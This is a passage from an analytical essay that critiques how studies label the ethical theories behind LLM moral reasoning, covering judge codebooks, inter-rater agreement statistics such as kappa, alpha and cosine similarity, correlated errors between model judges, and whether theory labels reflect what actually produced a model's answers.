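Suppose a utilitarian named Oskar counts every life equally and knows only how many people are in each group. If he can save either one person or five, he saves the five because that saves the most lives, and his gap is +1. If each group has two people, he thinks the outcomes are equally good and suggests tossing a coin. MoralLens would label this "choosing at random" and perhaps "morally equal", and his gap would be −1, even though his theory is the same in both cases.

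This happens in one of the paper's examples, where the choice is between two criminals and two women. The trace is written from "a utilitarian perspective (saving the most lives without bias)" and concludes that there is no reason to prefer either group and that the decision is essentially random. The judge labelled it with the rationales "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", which both count as deontological. The rationales fit the text, so the mistake comes from the table that assigns each rationale to a theory.

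The same problem affects one of the main findings. Every model's rationales were more deontological when the groups were the same size, and the difference grew with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But Oskar would produce the same pattern without adapting anything, and a more capable model might be better at recognizing that counting can't decide between groups of equal size. Recalculating the gaps with "choosing at random" and "morally equal" treated as neutral would show how much of the pattern remains. The judge's labels already exist, so this would need no new responses.

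In the vignettes with unequal groups, models that cited moral equality more often also saved the larger group more often. This is another sign that moral equality isn't specifically deontological. The pattern would make sense if the models reasoned, as Bentham would have, that every life counts the same and five is more than one.

"Saving the more vulnerable" is just as hard to place. A care ethicist might give that reason, but MoralLens has no care category, and some consequentialists give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. "Past contribution" looks misplaced in the other direction. Saving someone now can't change what they have already done for society, so this reason is probably about what the person deserves. Colby and Kohlberg's list put desert under fairness.

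Samway and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that some rationales could fit either theory or another one depending on context, and that what they call consequentialism is often only act utilitarianism. They also warn that the judge may have its own biases, and that models may not base their answers on the reasoning they write.

### A kappa from eight responses

Two graduate students in machine learning checked the judge's labels, one by coding 64 responses and the other by coding eight. Measured against the first student's labels, the judge had a precision of 0.849 (the share of its labels that the student also gave) and a recall of 0.854 (the share of the student's labels that it also gave). The students' agreement with each other on the eight responses they both coded was a Cohen's kappa of 0.808.

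An approximate standard error shows how little eight responses can establish:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items] / (1 − chance agreement)

Treat each response as one decision and assume that chance agreement is 0.25. A kappa of 0.808 then requires observed agreement of 0.856.

| Responses coded by both people | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
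|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.033 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The formula gives an upper limit of 1.13 for eight responses, which is above the maximum possible value of 1, so the approximation is poor for such a small sample. If chance agreement were 0.5, the lower limit would fall to 0.40. The true value could be excellent or well below what Krippendorff would accept even for tentative conclusions.

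(Treating each response as one decision is also a simplification. Eight responses with one label each can produce a kappa of 0.805 or 0.810 but nothing in between, so 0.808 probably comes from separate yes-or-no decisions about each rationale. That makes more than 100 decisions, but they still come from eight responses, and most of them must be agreements that a rationale is absent.)

All the checked responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and in all of them the reasoning came before the decision. Nobody checked the explanations written after a decision, which make up half of the paper's main comparison. If the judge detects consequentialist rationales more readily in one kind of text than in the other, some of the shift from 0.052 to 0.230 comes from the judge.

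Two of the 13 responses that the paper prints to illustrate its labels suggest what the judge's errors look like. In one, the car must spare either five men or five homeless people. The trace starts with the view that a random choice would be least biased, then leans towards the group of "higher social standing" to limit social disruption. The judge labelled it "Pick Randomly" and "Save the Underprivileged", although the second label contradicts the trace. In the other, a model saves two men rather than two boys on the grounds that the men have contributed more and, oddly, have longer to live. The judge recorded only the past contribution. It missed a consequentialist reason both times, but two examples are far too few to show a general bias.

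The students' task was to find rationales, not to assign theories. Perfect agreement on the rationales would therefore leave Oskar's problem untouched.

### Splitting 100 points among five theories

A judge can also score the theories directly. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), models judged 1,200 everyday scenarios in four prescribed steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. These were Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and Gauthier's contractarianism. The last two both base morality on agreement, Scanlon's on principles that nobody could reasonably reject and Gauthier's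 on what self-interested bargainers would accept.

This table shows which theory had the highest average score at each step.

| Step | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue | Deontology, 27.3 | Virtue ethics, 24.5 | Deontology, 23.9 |
| 2. Intentions and context | Deontology, 23.5 | Virtue ethics, 27.4 | Virtue ethics, 26.4 |
| 3. Multiple perspectives | Utilitarianism, 28.2 | Utilitarianism, 28.4 | Utilitarianism, 28.7 |
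| 4. Judgment | Deontology, 28.2 | Virtue ethics, 25.1 | Utilitarianism, 24.6 |

An even split would give each theory 20 points, so none of these leads is large. But the averages understate how one-sided individual steps are, because they include responses in which a different theory led. Within a single step, the leading theory received 36 points on average (median 35), and it received more than half of the points in only 8.1 percent of steps.

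Huang and colleagues then keep only the leading theory at each step and count how often it changes. Depending on the model, it changed in 55.4 to 57.7 percent of transitions between steps and stayed the same through all four steps in only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of responses. They interpret this as systematic deliberation with several theories.

Some of the switching probably comes from the prompt, because anyone who follows it will discuss intentions in the second step and other people's interests in the third, whatever theory they hold. Huang and colleagues accept that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may encourage models to compare costs and benefits, but they point out that the other steps also use neutral wording and produced no similar shift towards utilitarianism.

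### Near ties that look like changes of theory

Labeling each step with only the highest-scoring of five theories discards the size of the lead. If a judge gives deontology 35 points and utilitarianism 30 at one step, then 30 and 35 at the next, the response counts as having switched theories even though each score changed by only five points.

A calculation shows how often this could happen through judge error alone. The calculation assumes that the same two theories lead at two consecutive steps, that the text supports the same scores both times, and that the judge's errors make the difference between the two theories' scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points.

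| True lead, in points | Chance of an apparent switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | Less than 1% |

The 3 points are an assumption. Scoring each step several times would reveal the random part of the error, but the study scored each step only once. It also doesn't report the typical gap between first and second place, so the published averages don't show how many steps belong near the top of this table.

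The 18 responses printed in the paper's appendix contain many exact ties. Nine of the 18 are examples of "unstable" reasoning, in which the leading theory changes at every transition. Six of those nine have a tie for first place at some step, and in five of the six, breaking the tie the other way would remove at least one switch. One response is about someone who won't fetch chocolate from the pantry because it is Hershey's. In the second step, Qwen wrote only that one person wants a snack and the other may have a preference, and the judge gave all five theories 20 points. Contractualism led in the steps before and after, so treating the even split as "no change" would leave one switch instead of three.

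Ties can also hide switches. One of GPT-5's "stable" examples is about a wife who is angry over an unpaid bill and a husband who is badly depressed. Deontology led the first step, then tied with utilitarianism in the other three (25 each, 33 each and 30 each). The response counts as consistently deontological, but it would have switched to utilitarianism after the first step if utilitarianism had won the ties. In all these examples, the tie seems to go to whichever theory comes first in the scoring list, and deontology is at the top. If the code did this throughout, it inflated the number of steps that deontology led.

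The switches are not entirely random. If the leading theory at each step were chosen at random from the five, it would change in 80 percent of transitions and stay the same for all four steps in less than 1 percent of responses. The actual leading theories are much more persistent. Huang and colleagues also tried to change models' judgments with persuasive messages. Models changed or modified their judgment in 53 of 60 attempts on responses with switches, compared with 41 of 60 on consistent ones. This is some evidence that the measure picks up something real, although the reported p-value of 0.015 treats the 120 attempts as independent when they came from only 40 responses.

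This scheme has no counterpart to the Reddit corpus's "thin morality" label, so a step with no recognizable theory still has 100 points divided among the theories. Adding such a label would help. Researchers could also count a switch only when the new top-scoring theory leads by more than the judge's scores ordinarily vary.

### Testing the judge against known answers and against people

The best evidence that the judge can recognize the theories comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues told models which theory to use. They ran 90 scenarios through the three models under each theory.

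| Theory the models had to use | Responses where it scored highest | Average points it received | Transitions where the leader changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 100% | 76.5 | 10.8% |
| Deontology | 99.6% | 60.5 | 6.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 100% | 62.5 | 8.3% |
| Contractualism | 94.6% | 49.2 | 35.1% |
| Contractarianism | 94.2% | 53.0 | 43.3% |

The judge clearly distinguishes the theories when a model is instructed to apply one of them. This is an easy test, because the model will probably use the theory's vocabulary. Even so, when models were instructed to apply either of the two theories based on agreement, the leading theory changed in more than a third of transitions. Either the models drifted from their instructions or the judge had trouble telling these theories from similar ones. Ordinary steps are harder to classify, since the leading theory typically has only 35 points.

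Huang and colleagues also had three graduate assistants divide 100 points for a sample of ordinary steps. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the people's scores and the judge's. Cosine similarity multiplies the matching scores, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that lists in the same proportions get 1. With scores that are never negative, it is high almost automatically. Suppose the judge gives (40, 30, 20, 10, 0) and a person who hasn't read the text gives every theory 20:

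cosine = (20 × 40 + 20 × 30 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 0) / √(2000 × 3000) = 2000 / 2449 = 0.82

This person does even better if the judge's scores are closer together. Against (35, 25, 20, 15, 5), where the leading theory has the study's median score, the even split gets 0.89, higher than the average for the trained assistants.

Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether people and the judge agree on the top-scoring theory. A person who gives (30, 40, 20, 10, 0) disagrees with the judge's (40, 30, 20, 10, 0) about which theory comes first, yet the cosine is 0.97. The switching results depend entirely on the top-scoring theory, so the useful figure would be how often people and the judge put the same theory first. All three assistants had 20 items in common, so the researchers could also calculate how often they agree with each other, which the paper doesn't report for the theory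 scores.

A second comparison suggests that the judge disagreed with human raters about whether changes of theory were logically justified. The raters said yes in 94.4 percent of 90 judgments, which the paper presents as support for the method. But the judge's average score for justified transitions was only 0.185 to 0.191 out of 1, and nearly all of that comes from responses that never switched theory, which automatically get a 1. Without them, the average is between 0.01 and 0.03. Unless the raters saw a very unusual sample, the judge rejected almost all the transitions they approved.

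In the third comparison, the assistants rated the coherence of whole responses from 0 to 100. Their averages were nearly identical for responses that kept one theory (81.2), left a theory and came back (81.3) or switched constantly (81.2). The judge's averages on the 36 usable items were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4, in the same order. The judge had an advantage because it was given the theory label for each step and instructions to rate switching lower.

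Huang and colleagues warn against concluding that people can't notice the switches, because the rating form may have been too crude. The form gave a rule for how far to lower the rating for each switch, but only 23 of the 90 ratings followed it. The assistants used only nine values, and 35 of the ratings were exactly 80. The three averages are even closer together than random variation would normally make them, which also suggests that the assistants weren't using the scale to draw distinctions. A better form would show the label for each step and include a separate question about consistency of theory.

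### Changing the codebook

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues used shorter definitions than in their main study and a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, to classify the last step of 1,799 responses from six OpenAI models. The judge classified each step three times, and all three labels matched for 95 to 97 percent of them. The most common label was contractualism, at 35.5 percent. But the codebook defined contractualism as a view that "prioritizes relationships, empathy, and protection of vulnerable individuals", which, as they acknowledge, is much closer to care ethics than to Scanlon. In the main study, which used a definition taken from Scanlon, contractualism didn't have the highest average score at any step for any model. The judge and some of the models had also changed, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pilot shows that a judge can apply a label very consistently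 even when the label names the wrong theory.

The researchers also rescored the main study's responses with another list: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract. This time each theory got its own score from 0 to 100. The leading theory changed in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and step. For example, Llama's final step went from virtue ethics to consequentialism. Huang and colleagues call the findings qualitatively similar, which is fair for the rise of outcome-based reasoning at the third step but less so for the theory Llama ends with.

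Separate scores also let the judge rate a model highly on more than one theory, which a fixed budget of points would prevent. At the third step, GPT-5 scored 76.2 for consequentialism and 68.1 for deontology. Llama's second-highest score at that step was 61.6 for care ethics, which the main list did not include.

*MAEBE* (2025) uses a judge with categories for utilitarian, deontological, virtue and care reasoning, but also for appeals to authority and purity, which are closer to moral foundations than to theories. Some definitions list typical phrases, such as "moral duty" for deontology and "empathy" for care ethics. DeepSeek-V3.1's remark about a parent's "primary moral duty" contains the deontological phrase, but a different theory could justify that duty. The care category includes considering how actions affect specific individuals, which a utilitarian also has to do.

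*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much a codebook matters, though its subject is how models behave when users push them. Six model judges labelled 198 transcripts under two sets of rules. With simple marker rules written in advance, their agreement (kappa) with the author's labels was between 0.68 and 0.81. With a full codebook, it was between 0.84 and 0.91. The judges and transcripts were the same, so the improvement came from the change in rules.

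The improvement is in how closely the model judges agree with the person who wrote the codebook. When the author and two student assistants coded 50 other transcripts, their alpha was only 0.46, even though the assistants had spent about 45 minutes going over the codebook with the author. Alpha rose to 0.79 after the disagreements were settled, but according to the paper, this mostly measures how consistent one person's rulings were. Model judges may simply be better than busy students at following long instructions. The result doesn't show whether an independent reader would consider the labels correct.

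### Changing the judge

Agreement between judges depends heavily on what they are asked to identify. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude judge and a GPT judge to record which side each of 22,741 free-text answers took. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether an answer had taken a side at all, rather than which side it had taken.

Model judges find it harder to agree on features of the reasoning than on verdicts. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano scored 3,726 answers to everyday dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.72 for the number of people or groups considered, 0.57 for expressed uncertainty and 0.39 for the length of the longest chain of causes. Assigning a theory label seems to require at least as much interpretation as tracing a causal chain, since the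 judge has to work out what ultimately supports the verdict. These results don't measure agreement on theories directly, but they are a good reason not to infer it from high agreement on verdicts.

A judge also has to separate the reasons a model relies on from those it only mentions. In one MoralLens trace, the model describes homeless people's lives as "equally valuable" but then chooses to save five doctors because they are more useful to society. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, labelled only the future contribution rationale. That seems right, but it was told to list the rationales "present" in the text, and moral equality is also present. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) handles this better because its judge marks each rationale as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on, and then names the one that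 most influenced the stated decision.

Judges may also favour answers from their own family of models. The three judges in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) therefore never coded their own answers. MoralLens used a single Gemini judge for every model, including several from Google, so a comparison between companies could partly reflect how well the judge classifies reasoning from related models. Running a second judge from another company on a sample would be an easy way to test this.

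Adding more judges doesn't ensure that the labels are valid, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares judging without correct labels to "having the students mark each other's homework". It suggests checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features after morally irrelevant changes. Researchers could test a judge of theories in the same way, by rewriting a trace without words like "duty" and "utilitarian" while keeping its argument. If the label changed, the judge had been relying on the vocabulary. But a judge that kept the same label could still be consistently wrong, for example if its codebook classified every coin toss as deontology.

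## People and models coding the same moral texts

Rewriting a trace can show whether a judge is consistent, but not whether it reads moral texts the way people do. To test this, Machidon and colleagues had people and models label the same 500 short items. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, as did seven models. Three of the models were what the paper calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were open models from Google's Gemma family or based on it. People and models followed the same instructions and gave a verdict and a reason.

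### What the names in ETHICS mean

The items come from ETHICS, a dataset that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. It has five parts, and Machidon and colleagues chose 100 items from each.

| Part | Question about each item | How raters gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Is this action morally wrong? | If so, tick any of ten principles |
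| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse for not doing something? | Choose one of four statuses, then tick principles if the case is a moral one |
| Justice | Is this expectation reasonable? | Choose deserved, not deserved, partial, not partial or other |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two options is better? | Free text |
| Virtue ethics | Does this person show this trait? | Free text |

Each part is named after the theory that inspired its items, not the theory a respondent uses. Claude matched the human majority on 94 percent of the deontology items and 92 percent of the utilitarianism items, but these scores don't show that it reasons as a deontologist or a utilitarian. A utilitarian can recognize a weak excuse, and a Kantian can judge which of two events would be more pleasant for the person involved, which is all the original utilitarianism items require. A low score doesn't indicate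 a model's theory either. Gemma 12B matched the majority on 50.5 percent of the utilitarianism items, which is about chance. It probably had trouble with the format, since a model that understood the question and systematically preferred the worse option would have scored near zero.

The ten principles don't identify a theory either. The philosopher Robert Audi adapted them from Ross's duties, and they are harm, veracity, promissory fidelity, justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. The list has no option for "this has the best outcome overall", so a utilitarian would have to choose "harm" or "beneficence", which a follower of Ross might also choose.

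### Agreement on verdicts and on principles

Any two people gave the same verdict on 88.1 percent of items (Fleiss' kappa = 0.755), but they agreed much less about the reasons. In this table, the rows for principles show Jaccard overlap, and the other two rows show raw agreement.

| Reason | Between people | Between frontier models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
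| Commonsense principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Deontology status | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Part of the contrast arises because raters are less likely to match when they have ten principles to choose from than when they have two verdicts. We can roughly correct for chance by assuming that each rater ticked exactly one principle. For the commonsense items, harm made up 41.3 percent of the principles people ticked and respectfulness 18.4 percent. Two people ticking at random with these frequencies would match at least 22 percent of the time. An overlap of 0.420 is therefore at most about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with three quarters for the verdicts. The same calculation for the deontology items gives about 15 percent. The gap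 between verdicts and reasons is therefore real, and may be larger than it appears in the uncorrected figures.

People agree so well on the verdicts partly because the items are easy. ETHICS was designed to contain clear-cut cases and excludes those on which people disagreed. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the better of two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, with a kappa of only 0.32. They agreed almost perfectly (0.92) about whether the person described would benefit. Even identifying the verdict in someone else's text can be difficult. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two people sorting 59 texts by verdict reached a kappa of 0.588, and their average agreement with a model doing the same task was 0.411. So it isn't a general rule that people agree on verdicts and disagree on reasons.

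Machidon and colleagues also compared each model with the human majority. The frontier models matched it on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of items, with kappas of 0.849 to 0.857. These are higher than the kappa for agreement between people, but they seem to use a different estimate of chance agreement. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 0.51 for the human kappa and 0.22 for the model kappas, perhaps because the model calculation pooled the differently named verdicts from all five parts. With 0.51 for both, the models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77, almost the same as the human kappa. Matching a majority is also easier than matching one person, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes.

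The paper emphasizes that people and models give different reasons, but on principles a model differs from a person only slightly more than two people differ from each other (0.350 against 0.420, and 0.235 against 0.265). The totals are better evidence of a real difference, because they would be similar if people and models differed only at random. On the deontology items, people most often chose the status "irrelevant" (37.9 percent), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

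Another reported difference, in how often people and models cited promissory fidelity, is less certain. On the deontology items, people cited it more than any other principle, and models cited it much less. But raters ticked principles on these items only if they had treated the case as a moral one, and models did so far more often than people. The principles people ticked therefore come partly from different items than those models ticked. Comparing only items on which both a person and a model ticked a principle would show how much of the difference remains.

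### The stolen car at the toll booth

One of the deontology items consists of the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver's reply, "No because I stole this car."

All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. They then had to classify it as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Two of the people chose "irrelevant", but every model chose "morally wrong". Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to the theft instead of assessing whether it was relevant to the toll.

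That may be what happened, but both descriptions are true. Stealing a car is wrong, and it doesn't exempt anyone from paying a toll. The form accepts only one answer, so a rater who believes both has to guess which one the researchers want. The researchers could settle this by telling raters to choose "irrelevant" whenever the excuse has no bearing on the duty, even if it describes something wrong.

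Another item suggests that wording is part of the problem. In it, someone who is soon supposed to walk the dog says no because they walked him yesterday. All three people again chose "irrelevant", while several models chose "morally wrong". Having walked a dog yesterday isn't wrong, so that label can't have described the content of the excuse. It may have applied to leaving the dog indoors today. If so, the people were labelling the excuse, and the models were labelling the conduct it was supposed to justify.

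Neither answer to the toll-booth item favours a particular theory. A utilitarian can say that the road costs the same to maintain whoever owns the car, and a deontologist can say that the duty to pay applies to thieves too. Both could call the excuse irrelevant and add that the theft was wrong.

### Several good reasons or an unclear codebook

Machidon and colleagues don't think low overlap on the principles is simply a failure of annotation, because one act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once. This is plausible for the commonsense items, where a rater who ticks "harm" might also accept "respectfulness" but not have thought of it. An unclear codebook seems a better explanation for the toll-booth item, where "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" are answers to different questions rather than good reasons for the same verdict.

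Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by changing the form. Suppose one rater stops after ticking the first good reason, while another ticks four, including that one. Their overlap is 0.25, even if the first rater would have accepted all four. Requiring a yes or no for each of the ten principles would remove this difference in thoroughness. If overlap then rose sharply, the raters had mostly recognized the same reasons on the original form too.

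Researchers could also show raters the principles that others ticked and ask whether each one applies. If most raters accepted them, that would support the idea that several good reasons apply. When a rater rejects a principle, the researchers would need to ask why, because the rater may have understood a codebook term such as "reparation" differently, or may disagree about the case itself, such as whether anyone was harmed.

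A third test is to rewrite the codebook and code the texts again. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this for one of 14 political science studies they replicated. That study examined whether American officials' advice during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

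The three people were the authors. They had already coded the same texts once, and they wrote the new rules, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge that isn't in the codebook. But most of the recent models, which had only the written instructions, also agreed more with the people under the new rules. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the longer codebook was harder for them to follow. A clearer codebook could probably also raise agreement on the toll-booth item.

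### Texts that divide everyone

In one of Nakamura and colleagues' replications, raters decided whether short passages from party manifestos contained moral rhetoric. Pairs of raters agreed 84.7 percent of the time, but alpha was only 0.460. Those two figures imply that raters marked about 17 percent of passages as moral, so they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. They only had to say whether moral language was present, which should be easier than naming the theory behind it.

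The study's main finding is that models and people have trouble with the same concepts. Human agreement was higher in seven of the 14 studies than in the other seven.

| | Average alpha between people | Alpha between people and models (oldest model excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models and people also have trouble with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the 13 models matched a given person on about 89 percent of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, and on 66 percent when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. This is fair, although people and models could misunderstand a badly defined concept in the same way.

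They also recommend using several models to find the difficult texts, which people can then review. In their data, models disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided people. But this method would miss the toll-booth item, because the models all chose "morally wrong" while the people were split.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

On the commonsense principles, the frontier models overlapped with each other far more than people did (0.687 against 0.420). Harm and respectfulness made up about 60 percent of the principles ticked in both groups, so heavier use of one or two principles doesn't explain the models' higher overlap. The models may be more careful than people, who get tired and skip options. They may also share habits of interpretation, because they learn from similar text and go through similar training.

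On questions with known answers, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors.

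The same problem affects models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors have that correlation, one will also be wrong on about 60 percent of the items the other gets wrong, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent.

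Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

For the three frontier judges, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. On a separate set of 300 pairs, the majority vote of the same three judges was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge (71 percent). Choosing frontier judges from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from Google alone. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier judges raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on the first set, but the larger group's majority was right less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5 against 93.3 percent).

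These studies could count errors because they had an answer key. No key exists for the principles in Machidon and colleagues' study, so the models' high overlap could come from a shared correct reading or a shared mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and conventions missing from the instructions, and says that its data can't distinguish between them. An unstated convention would explain the toll-booth item well. Most of the people may have assumed that the status described the link between the excuse and the duty, while the models had no reason to.

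### Whether experts agree more

In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied moralization, which they define as using a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering" is an example, while a neutral report about research on child poverty is not. Five people with different levels of experience classified the same 150 German passages: the project leader, two doctoral researchers who had worked on the project for more than a year, and two student assistants who had joined a few months earlier.

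The three experienced raters agreed with each other more than the students did. On average, they marked 38 percent of passages as moralizing, while the students marked 23 to 24 percent and the models 59 percent. All the raters had the same detailed instructions, so the experienced ones must have been using something the instructions didn't convey. Becker and colleagues suggest that everyday ideas of moralizing are narrower than the project's definition, which people learn by working with it.

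This expertise is familiarity with one project, so the higher agreement may not extend to people outside it. The study would have been more informative if it had included linguists from another university working from the same written instructions.

The students agreed with the models more than the experienced raters did, even though the share of passages the students marked as moralizing was further from the models' share. A student who marks 24 percent of passages and a model that marks 59 percent must disagree on at least 35 percent of them, so good agreement between students and models was impossible. People and models clearly took opposite sides on 12 passages, and in ten of these the model's answer was borderline but defensible. Elsewhere, many of the models' apparent mistakes came from treating words such as "duty" and "responsibility" as moralizing when the text was only descriptive.

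The choice of raters can affect agreement more than the choice of texts. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had five annotators look for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. The guidelines were the same for each batch, but alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753, depending mostly on which annotators worked on the batch. Assigning theory labels often requires a similar skill, because the rater has to work out why a speaker thinks a stated fact matters. A single alpha from two raters could therefore depend heavily on who they were.

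Subject experts also have difficulty coding the texts that divide models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with relevant doctorates for two of their studies. The experts agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60 percent of the time on the texts that most divided the models, the same rate as the paper's three authors. Each study had only ten texts of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large.

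### Philosophers as raters

People who assign theory labels are usually students, crowd workers or the researchers themselves. Keshmirian and colleagues, for example, took about 1 percent of their models' arguments and asked crowd workers to rate how far each one supported a utilitarian approach and a deontological one. The average utilitarian ratings correlated at 0.581 with the models' own scores. But the models' scores were only acceptability ratings, so much of the correlation could have come from raters who took an argument's verdict as a sign of its theory.

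The closest work with trained philosophers concerns a different task. For the MoReBench dataset, philosophers listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should contain. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write lists for the same dilemmas and compared them with the philosophers' lists. Lists by three frontier models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68 to 72 percent. A model's answer can therefore omit considerations that the model would list as relevant. That supports Machidon and colleagues' view that raters who give different reasons may still accept each other's.

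The coverage figures may be too high, though. Lists by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists did. Either small models are nearly as good at this as frontier models, or the model judge that compared the lists counted vague matches. Checking each list against the philosophers' points for an unrelated dilemma would show how much coverage a generic list gets.

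In a separate comparison of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. This again suggests that one case can raise many reasonable considerations and that a single expert's list will omit some.

Philosophers don't always follow a codebook either. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the philosophers' lists broke MoReBench's rule that the items should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

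None of this measures whether two philosophers would assign the same theory label to a model's answer. A study could test that by giving several philosophers the same model answers and codebook and asking them to label the answers independently. The group should include people who disagree about the theories, such as followers of Slote and Held. If their agreement improved once the codebook specified a version of care ethics, the earlier disagreement would have been about the theories, not the answers.

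## Whether the label describes what produced the answer

Even if several philosophers agreed on the label for an answer, the label could still be wrong about how the model reached its verdict. In Madur's study, DeepSeek-V3.1 permitted an unemployed parent to steal for hungry children, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. It explained that the professional treats the supermarket and its employees merely as a means, and that theft violates property rights and the duty to follow just laws, whatever the thief's social position. A rater would be right to label that text deontological. But if DeepSeek had been following those principles, it should have condemned the parent too. The obvious difference between the cases is need, which is irrelevant under those principles.

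Researchers have tried to study the process behind a model's answer more directly by asking the model which theory it used, testing whether its reasoning trace shows what drove the answer, and looking for theories in its internal activations.

### Self-labels with thinking on and off

Madur ran 100 scenarios on five models, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and compared the majority answers. The last two columns of the table show how many of the traces from thinking mode contained any word from Madur's keyword list, and how often the theory with the most keywords matched the self-label.

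| Model | Verdict changed | Self-label changed | Traces with a keyword | Match with self-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 25 of 286 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 298 of 298 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 264 of 265 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 91 of 200 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% | 296 of 296 | 0.92 |

Self-labels changed more often than verdicts in every model. Part of this difference is expected, because a model chooses among six labels but only two verdicts.

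Some of the changes are probably ordinary variation. Even within the same mode, the three self-labels for a scenario differed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Suppose that on some scenarios a model picks one label two thirds of the time and another one third of the time. Three repeats would disagree on two thirds of these scenarios, so 22 visible disagreements imply about 33 such scenarios. Two separate majority votes would then differ on 38 percent of the 33, or about 13 scenarios, with no change in the model. With 4 visible disagreements, the number would be about 2. Verdicts varied on at most 7 scenarios, so for them it would be at most about 4. Comparing two sets of three runs in the same mode would show how much of the 9 to 19 percent is due to thinking.

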